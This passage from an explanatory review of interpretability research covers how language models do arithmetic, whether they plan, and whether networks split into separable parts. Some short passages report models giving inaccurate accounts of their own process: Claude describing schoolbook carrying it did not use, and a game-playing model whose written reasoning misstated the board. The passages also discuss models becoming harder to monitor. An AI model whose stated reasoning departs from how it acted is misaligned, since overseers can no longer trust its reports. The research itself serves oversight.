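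They tested the circuit by fixing each component outside it at that component's average activity. The circuit kept 96% of the original performance on their measure. The measure compares the score of the correct answer with the highest score of any answer, so the 96% is not the share of problems the circuit got right. They then found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation, or about 3,200 across 16 layers. For each pair of operations, an average of 54% of the neurons that mattered for either one mattered for both.

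The researchers plotted when each of these neurons became active and found five kinds of heuristic:

- **Range:** the neuron responds when a number or the result is in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** it responds when a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when the first number is even.
- **Digit pattern:** it responds to certain digits, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
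- **Identical numbers:** it responds when both numbers are the same, which in subtraction makes 0 the answer.
- **Several results:** in division, it favours a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

A few weak rules can be enough to pick out an answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron slightly raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules both fit 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 also fits the third. The network outputs the number whose score the most neurons raise.

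Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic. They counted a match when the heuristic predicted at least 60% of the problems that most affected the neuron. This test is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. For example, half of all numbers are even, so a neuron with no preference for even numbers would score about 50% on an even-number rule by chance.

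The ablation experiments are better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. Accuracy stayed above zero partly because other heuristics still contributed to the right answer. The researchers then used only the numbers in a problem and its correct result to choose which neurons to switch off. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

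Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristic neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support, so the mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. Earlier versions of Pythia-6.9B, saved during training, already relied on heuristics, and the researchers found no sign that these had replaced a different method. Language models may therefore not go through the same sudden change as the small network that learned to add on dials.

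### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number *a* roughly as a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle on each of four dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The dial that repeats every 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the one that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. They call this a generalised helix, because a point that moves steadily forward while circling traces a helix.

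To test whether the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. But on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the activations, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

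Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models then add with the Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices together. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer. About 4,600 neurons, or 1% of the total, were enough for the model to complete 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

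Kantamneni and Tegmark have fairly good evidence for the main step's inputs and outputs, but they couldn't isolate the calculation itself, which they suspect involves multiplying sines and cosines. They also think the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

### An estimate and a last digit

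In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online collection of interpretability research, the company's researchers describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in 2025. They traced which features influenced the answer and found two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the result. It has features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92.
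- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign of that method in their trace. The model had presumably learned the explanation from text and the calculation from training on many sums, so the two did not have to match.

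The feature for 6 + 9 is a single entry in an addition table, but the model uses it in many situations. It helps the model complete tables of costs and predict the end times of astronomical measurements. It also helps the model date an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, by in effect adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is encouraging for the separable-parts view, because they could swap one component and correctly predict the effect on a task that doesn't look like arithmetic. They still don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

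### Comparing lengths and weights

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) studies how models answer questions such as whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m. An exact method would convert both lengths to the same unit. A model could also use two shortcuts, preferring the larger number and preferring the larger unit. Here the first favours 110 cm and the second favours 1.2 m.

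The researchers tested seven models with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights. All of them were accurate when one quantity was much larger and became less accurate as the two got closer. To find out why, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a model preferred each answer, using either the exact difference between the quantities or a combination of simple cues. They measured differences on a logarithmic scale, on which multiplying a quantity by ten always counts as the same step. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, comparing metric lengths:

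| What the prediction used | Variation explained, all questions | Variation explained, near ties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference between the quantities | 69% | 2% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

In the near ties, where the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller one, the model's preferences were almost unrelated to the correct answer but easy to predict from the two shortcuts. Across all questions, which variable predicted best depended on the method of prediction. When the researchers allowed the effect of each variable to level off at extreme values, the exact difference became the best predictor overall, though it was still poor for near ties.

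Sasaki and colleagues also altered the model's activations, and could steer its answers most effectively by changing the parts that corresponded to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. This fits both the heuristic account and an exact method. On a logarithmic scale, those two differences add up to exactly the difference between the quantities, so a model could compare numbers and units separately and still always be right. The errors on near ties are stronger evidence for heuristics.

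The researchers warn that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar point about language models in general. They suggest asking which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, rather than whether the model as a whole relies on shallow tricks or on principles.

### Rival findings or different levels?

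Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain why the first team found a bag of heuristics and the second found an algorithm. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the level of description. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 is a digit heuristic in the first account, while in the second it reads one position on a circle that repeats every ten. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could similarly read the part of the helix that tracks a number's size.

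A set of heuristics can also form an exact algorithm. Neither Claude's estimate of the sum nor its last digit is enough alone. But numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the two paths together always give the right answer if the estimate is never off by five or more. Someone could try to verify the model's addition by proving that limit on the error, without checking every sum. If the estimate is sometimes off by six, the two paths are only a good rule of thumb, and a list of the features wouldn't be enough to tell which case is true.

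The two accounts make different predictions about GPT-J's middle layers. If the model uses the Clock, these layers build a representation of the sum, and changing that representation should change the answer predictably. In an unordered bag of heuristics, neurons promote answers directly, so the model doesn't need to represent the sum first. The helix for the sum in the middle layers favours the Clock, but the case is incomplete because no one has found the calculation that produces the helix. The models' mistakes don't show which account is right, because an algorithm that runs on noisy numbers also makes mistakes.

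The same question arises for small networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for the task, so the Clock and the Pizza might be two ways of carrying it out. That shorter explanation might be enough to show why networks can add pairs they have never seen. But predicting where a network is most likely to fail requires knowing which method it uses, because numbers on opposite sides of a circle are a problem for the Pizza and not for the Clock.

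AI models in 2026 can reason well enough to prove theorems that had been open for decades, so the question is how they compute. The arithmetic experiments mostly used much smaller models and required an immediate answer. A model that can write out its work can instead follow an exact procedure on the page, even if it relies on a heuristic for each step. People do this when they add long numbers in columns, usually remembering that 6 + 9 is 15 instead of working it out.

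Sasaki and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model trained to reason in writing before it answers. The model often converted the units explicitly, sometimes in both directions, but on easy questions it might just note that one quantity was much larger. Researchers could check the written conversions without examining the network's internals. They would still have to establish that the model's answer depends on what it wrote, because Claude correctly explained one way to add 36 and 59 after using another.

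## Whether models contain a general planning process

A model that adds with rules of thumb could still have a general method for deciding what to do. The one-algorithm view predicts that capable models use a single planning process for chess, travel arrangements and computer code. If they do, researchers could try to find that process and replace its goal, as Wentworth proposed. If a model plans differently for each kind of task, or only recalls responses that worked in training, there is no single planning process to find.

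### What counts as planning

Look-ahead means working out where future actions would lead before choosing the present one. Search goes further and compares several possible courses of action. Both require a world-model to predict the results of actions.

Good results alone don't show that a system plans, because a large enough store of responses could produce them too. Nor is it enough to find information about the future in a model's activations. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read one property from the activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. They count a language model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that meets two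 conditions:

- It causes the model to write that word.
- It also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent acting in an environment as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Extra time before acting should also help a planner, but it doesn't improve a stored response.

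### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network has 109 million weights and scores every legal move in a single pass, yet its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600. It processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes tokens, so researchers can examine its activations square by square.

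The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

To test this, they patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) had a large enough effect, on average, to cut a 50% probability of the right move to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, would have cut it only to about 37%.

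They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the immediate one. The network computes about 1.5 million attention values for each position. Setting only the value for this connection to zero had an effect large enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks, and seem to compute what a piece could do after its follow-up move. A probe correctly identified the square of the follow-up move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

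A network might also treat h4 as important because it recognised a familiar checkmate pattern, without working through the moves. The flow of information between the two squares makes this less likely, but Jenner and colleagues couldn't describe the exact algorithm. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, and their results were weaker when the opponent didn't reply by capturing the piece that had just moved. They followed only one line of play, so they showed look-ahead but not search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, although this varied greatly with the position.

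*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead, so someone who found the look-ahead mechanism would still need to know when it determines the move. Chess may also be an unusually favourable case for finding look-ahead, since this network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches. The attention heads that follow knights and rooks are also specific to chess and would not help with a task such as planning a holiday.

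### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. Its designers gave it no explicit world-model and no planning program. Its network runs three rounds of computation before each action.

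The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. When they drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

They could also watch the plans develop. The agent extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes dropped an obvious route that was blocked. When they made it stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate, which a simple store of responses wouldn't explain. The agent also formed plans in levels unlike those in training, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared.

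The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the agent's plans. The researchers built levels with a short solution and a longer one, then altered the agent's activations to rule out the short route and point towards the long one. Depending on which layer they altered, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of levels, compared with 28–34% after random changes of similar size. They got it to push a box the long way in 56–81% of levels, compared with 4–32% for random changes.

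This is fairly direct evidence of planning, and it partly resembles retargeting. But the researchers changed only the agent's route and not its goal, as it still put every box on a target. Its plans also consist of arrows on squares, which suit Sokoban but have no obvious use in writing an email. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but in a separate agent trained for that game. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

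### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model handles many tasks with the same weights, so evidence from language models bears more directly on whether planning is general. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had not waited until the end of the second line to find a rhyme.

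These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed the rest or because the model doesn't always plan.

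Other researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What’s the plan?*, proposed simpler tests for it, and Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared 14 models from three families. For example, Ma and Rui gave a model a line ending in "fright" but replaced some activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". They then counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". They made the change either at the rhyme word itself or at the line break:

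| Model | New rhyme after a change at the rhyme word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the largest model of every family, probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. The others went back to the rhyme word when producing the rhyme. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and it shows where Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme but does not show that it has chosen a word.

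Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights on an easier task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". Only the 14-billion-weight model did this consistently. When it succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When choosing between "is" and "are", some smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

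When writing couplets, the larger Qwen3 models met only the first condition. Hanna and Ameisen could often switch a model to a new rhyme, but the words it then wrote led up to that rhyme no better than its original line had. They conclude that these models acquire planning piecemeal, with different circuits for articles and for couplets. This is evidence against a shared planner in these models, though much larger models might combine such circuits.

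### Accurate predictions from local rules

A network can have a world-model without a compact way to compute it. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of discs by turning them over, and had it predict legal next moves. The model never saw a board, but probes on its activations could classify each square almost perfectly as empty, occupied by the current player, or occupied by the opponent.

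In 2024, researchers in a training program run by Neel Nanda examined how the network computes this. They found evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc beside an opponent's disc, and the next disc in that line is the player's, then the opponent's disc changes hands. The team's best guess was that the network uses only such rules, although they couldn't exclude a single short algorithm alongside them. One commenter thought this might be close to the best solution for a network with that design, and another suggested looking for grokking.

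The Othello network is weak evidence about planning because it only had to predict legal moves, not good ones. It does show that researchers can find a tidy representation of the world and still have to explain a long list of rules that underlie it.

In a study of planetary orbits, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues identify a different gap between predicting the world and understanding it. Kepler described the shapes of orbits well enough to predict where planets would go. Newton explained those shapes with a force that also governs falling apples. The study tests which kind of knowledge a network has acquired. The researchers train a network on orbits, give it a little data from a new but related task, and see how it fills in the rest. If the network has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should tend to extrapolate in line with Newton's forces.

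The network predicted orbits very accurately but did not recover the force of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports the same result even for a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that networks extrapolated based on which moves were legal next. A planner that relied on this kind of knowledge might do well in familiar situations but fail to predict the effect of something new, such as a second sun. The orbit experiment doesn't show that networks can't learn laws like gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* leaves the cause of the failure open and focuses on the assumptions built into the network.

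### The shallow-circuits argument

A forum post from early 2026 argues that language models can be highly capable without a general planner. It describes them as giant lookup tables whose entries are circuits, stored in superposition. Each circuit is shallow, because the network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. The circuits can correct one another's errors and use one another's results. In the author's experience, models stuck on a problem often try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to construct a new one.

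If this is right, safety might largely consist of finding and removing bad circuits. The author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them. Checking a quadrillion circuits at a million a second would take about 32 years, although many computers could share the work. Combinations of circuits would also have to be checked, as with Olah's features.

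Commenters objected that shallow circuits can add up to something much deeper, as logic gates do in a computer. Some participants also thought that a model's planning suffers because each token it writes can pass on only about ten bits of information. Others replied that a model can consult its internal activations from earlier positions as well as the words it has written. Claude's "rabbit", for example, shaped the line before the word appeared in the text. The author agreed that long written reasoning allows many more steps, but hadn't worked out how this affects the argument.

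### Planning with and without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can plan without writing anything down. Their task is like a map with several roads of equal length leading out of one town. The model is told which towns are neighbours and which town is at the end of one road, and has to name the first town on that road. All the roads look alike near the start, so the model has to trace the connections. With five roads, a random guess is right a fifth of the time.

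The researchers trained each model on roads of a single length and gave it feedback only on its final answer. A tiny network with 1.6 million weights learned to plan three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with extra training on the task, reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't train, reached seven with examples and with its written reasoning turned off. A model only had to do detectably better than guessing, so these figures are generous. When the researchers taught models to write out the route backwards from the destination, the models solved problems of 20 steps, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 training updates.

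The limit seems to come mainly from what models can discover in training. Models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five-step problems could sometimes solve eight-step ones. Small networks that other researchers had trained on a mixture of short and long problems could plan at least 15 steps almost perfectly. The seven-step figure may also be outdated, since GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

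Models that reason in writing may not plan the whole solution internally before they start. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models' activations during written reasoning and found that they mostly supported the next few steps, not the overall course. If so, the model develops its plan as it writes. The weights need only produce a sensible next step from the text so far, and planning happens through the whole loop of reading, computing and writing. A researcher who looked for a planner in the weights might find many skills that contribute to planning but no single component that plans.

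The planning a model writes out is not always a reliable record of how it chose its action, which limits its use for oversight. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a language model that learned a game like noughts and crosses through reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its look-ahead, describing how each player would respond. But on one board with a single O and six empty squares, it wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, then chose a perfect move anyway. It can't have found that move by reasoning correctly from the board it described. The study interprets this as the model responding to features of the prompt instead of searching internally.

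### What a shared planner would require

The chess network, the Sokoban agent and Claude provide good evidence that training can produce planning without anyone programming it. They don't show that any one model uses the same planner for everything, because the chess and Sokoban networks each play only one game, and the work on Claude's couplets didn't test whether the same mechanism plans anything else.

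To find a shared planner, researchers would have to study one model on tasks with little in common, such as writing a couplet, choosing a train route and ordering the steps of a repair. They would first need causal evidence that the model plans in each task. Then they would look for components that planning depends on in every task. Ablating these should impair planning throughout but leave the model able to recall train times and recognise rhymes. Otherwise, the components might be ones the model needs for almost everything, such as an attention head that copies words.

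Some evidence suggests that planning can be separated from knowledge. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that rhyme planning and factual recall use different mechanisms within the same model, and that methods that worked on recall failed on planning. But the rhyme-planning mechanism could be separate from factual recall and still be useful only for rhymes.

A more demanding test would be to work out how the model represents a goal in two of the tasks, use that to predict where the goal enters in the third, and change it there. If the model then made a competent new plan, choosing different trains and allowing time for the connections, that would be good evidence of a common process. If it only named the new destination at the end of the old route, the researchers would have changed the answer without finding the process that produces the plan.

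## Whether trained networks can be taken apart

The proposed test for a shared planner assumes that researchers can disable planning without disabling much else. The separable-parts view requires that most of a network's functions can be individually disabled in this way.

### Clusters and masks

Early tests looked for separate groups of neurons or weights. Filan and colleagues (*Clusterability in Neural Networks*, 2021) treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and large weights are strong links. They then used an algorithm to group the neurons so that most strong links stayed inside a group. Trained image classifiers usually divided more cleanly than untrained networks with random weights, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled within each layer.

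However, strong links don't show what a group of neurons does. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) acknowledges that the method also ignores whether a link is positive or negative, so it treats a neuron that excites another the same as one that suppresses it.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, proposed a test based on function. They freeze the weights of a trained network and learn a mask that keeps only the weights needed for one task. Then they invert the mask, removing those weights and restoring the others. If those weights serve only that task, the network should now fail at it but still perform the other tasks.

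### Separating functions that share neurons

Two functions can use all the same neurons and still be separable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of separation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two quantities, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2:

- Separation by neurons: one neuron holds *a* and the other holds *b*, so switching off a neuron erases one quantity.
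- Separation by rotation: the neurons hold *a* + *b* = 5 and *a* − *b* = 1. Switching off either one damages both quantities. But the directions for *a* and *b* are at right angles, so rotating the axes lines them up with the two quantities. To erase *b*, a researcher sets both neurons to 3.
- Separation by a general linear map: the neurons hold *a* + *b* = 5 and *b* = 2. The two directions are now 45 degrees apart, so the map has to skew the space as well as rotate it. Erasing *b* changes the neurons to 3 and 0, and erasing *a* changes them to 2 and 2.

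In a real layer, the researchers multiply the list of activations *h* by a table of numbers *Q* to get *z* = *Qh*. They divide *z* into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. To ablate A, they set its block to zero and convert the list back into activations. They train *Q* so that each block contains enough information for its own function, and they limit how far *Q* can stretch the space.

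They then measure how close the result is to a double dissociation:

index = max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B))

S_A is the intended drop in accuracy on A when the researchers ablate A, and S_B is the intended drop on B when they ablate B. C_A is the unwanted drop on A when they ablate B, and C_B is the unwanted drop on B when they ablate A. The index compares the smaller intended drop with the larger unwanted drop.

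One experiment used small recurrent networks, which update the same 256 neurons at each moment in time. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue that told it which to judge. These are the average results for ten networks with a general linear map:

| Part ablated | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
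| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the larger side effect is 3.6 points, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing is right half the time on this task, so even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37. Separating the two judgments by neurons or by rotation scored close to zero. Ablating the remainder harmed both judgments (last row), so they also share some machinery.

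The main experiment used networks that had learned 11 tasks. Earlier researchers had found specialised groups of neurons in networks whose neurons use a function called softplus, which gives only positive outputs. They had not found them in networks that use tanh, which keeps outputs between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two very different tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger:

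| Kind of network | Index for neurons | Index after rotation | Index after a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for groups of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So the tanh networks have separable functions, but researchers who examine one neuron at a time won't find them. In the softplus networks, the general linear map scored lower than the rotation, even though a rotation is a special case of a general linear map, so the search doesn't always find the best split.

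A flexible enough map might separate anything, so Saha and colleagues checked whether theirs was creating the division itself. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also failed on overlapping tasks. When one task was to compare two stimuli and the other to compare them after a delay, the best index was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. These failures make the successes more convincing, but they also show that related skills may not be separable.

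Saha and colleagues also studied larger networks that other people had trained. In language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights, they looked for one subspace, or set of directions, for grammar and another for meaning. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, the meaning subspace matched sentences by grammar about 5% as often as the grammar subspace did. No grouping of neurons gave the grammar subspace any advantage.

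This is weaker evidence than the results for the small networks, because the researchers tested which sentences were close together in each subspace but didn't ablate the subspaces to see what the model could no longer do. Information can be present in a direction that a network doesn't depend on. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion fairly well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

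The method also separates only two functions at a time, and someone has to choose them and supply examples of each. It could test whether a suspected mechanism is separate from another, but it wouldn't reveal a mechanism nobody had thought of.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition doesn't require a list of functions. It splits a network's weights into simple parts, of which few are needed on any input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire and elsewhere applied it to a whole language model, though a small one. They write each table of weights *W* as a sum:

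W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is one part, which measures how much of the pattern *v* is present in the incoming activations and adds a corresponding amount of the pattern *u* to the output. The method can use more parts than the table has rows or columns, so it can handle superposition.

The parts have to meet four requirements:

- Together they add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
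- Removing any combination of the parts it doesn't need leaves its output nearly unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

A second network learns to estimate which parts are needed on each input. The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose one part raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded parts together would not detect that the network uses these two. Removing only one would change the score and show that both are used.

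Without this requirement, the training program could also create a separate part for every training example, each producing the right output for that example only. The result would be a lookup table that matched the network's answers but had nothing to do with how it computes them. The requirement rules this out because parts for other examples would spoil the output if some of them stayed switched on.

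With just 300 unneeded parts, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to keep some and remove the rest, which is too many to try. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore choose ablations adversarially. Their training program searches for the combination that does the most damage, then adjusts the parts to withstand it.

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. The method found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. Allowing up to eight times as many parts barely changed the number in use, which suggests that the method doesn't keep dividing the same mechanism into smaller pieces. Some parts spanned several attention heads. One pair directed attention to recent tokens in most of the heads in a layer, so studying each head separately would have revealed only fragments of this mechanism.

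### How a small model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two main routes to this prediction. One uses the last attention layer to carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to the next position. The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns. Removing one part from the first route changed the model's top prediction to "his".

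Six parts, almost all on these two routes, were enough to give "her" a probability of 90%. That is higher than the whole model gave it, which is a warning sign that the six parts may not be a complete explanation. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to ablate the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%.

When they repeated the analysis and required the explanation to withstand such ablations, it grew to 150 parts. The worst ablation they found still reduced the probability to 44%. They describe the two main routes but don't try to explain all 150 parts. They suspect that many published circuits, like the six-part version, look simple because researchers tested them without looking for damaging combinations.

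The separable-parts view may face a practical problem even when the parts are real, because explaining a single pronoun in a tiny model takes 150 of them. But explanations may share much of their content. For "The prince lost", the researchers found 160 parts, 95 of which also appeared at the same position in the explanation for the princess version.

### Editing a part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by editing one of its parts. Several parts were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face. The researchers replaced the output pattern of one of these parts with a pattern that promotes the letter "o", so the model tended to write surprised faces. Because they knew what the part did, they could make the change without training the model on examples.

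Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better than the manual edit and had fewer effects on other text. Fine-tuning on only ten examples disturbed text in general more than the manual edit did. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons, so the experiment doesn't show how often such an edit would work.

The decomposition has other shortcomings. When the researchers kept only the parts the method identified as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. The parts withstood a short search for damaging ablations much better than a long one, and after 160 steps the model's predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to expect, since a thorough search may exploit tiny interactions that never matter in practice. Their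 diagrams show which parts influence which others, but not the exact calculation that connects them.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and they train the parts to be sparse. Their finding that each token needs only 205 parts is therefore not independent evidence that networks are modular. A better test is whether those parts can reproduce the model's performance and keep working when the rest are removed. So far they do this only partially.

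### More than one list of features

Sparse autoencoders have a different problem, which is that the features they find depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders recover one complete list of basic features, and showed that the lists were incomplete by combining dictionaries of different sizes. They then trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many features in large dictionaries were combinations of features from a smaller one.

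A large dictionary might have one feature for Paris where a smaller one uses a mixture of features for France and for capital cities. Either could be useful, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size that suits the task. But this is a problem for Olah's hope of checking a model's features one by one, because one dictionary might leave out features that another includes. The problem arises even within a single model, whether or not separately trained models have the same features.

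### Skills that overlap

Michaud's theory that knowledge comes in indivisible units suggested that we might understand a network by listing its units. In later experiments, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found that skills can depend on one another and overlap inside a network (*On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025). Their networks received a string of 0s and 1s and had to output whether the number of 1s in certain positions was odd or even. Other digits in the string indicated which positions to count. Some problems combined several smaller ones.

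One such problem involved 16 positions, made up of four groups of four. When the training data also included the four smaller problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one. When the networks trained only on the combined problem, none of the 40 learned it, even though the skill was narrow.

The researchers then trained networks on two combined problems that used different positions, and tried to delete the second skill while keeping the first. They removed as many neurons as they could, starting with those that mattered least for the first problem, and retrained the network briefly. The retraining was too short to teach a combined problem from scratch, so any skill that returned must have partly survived the removal. The retraining often recovered some of the second skill as well as the first.

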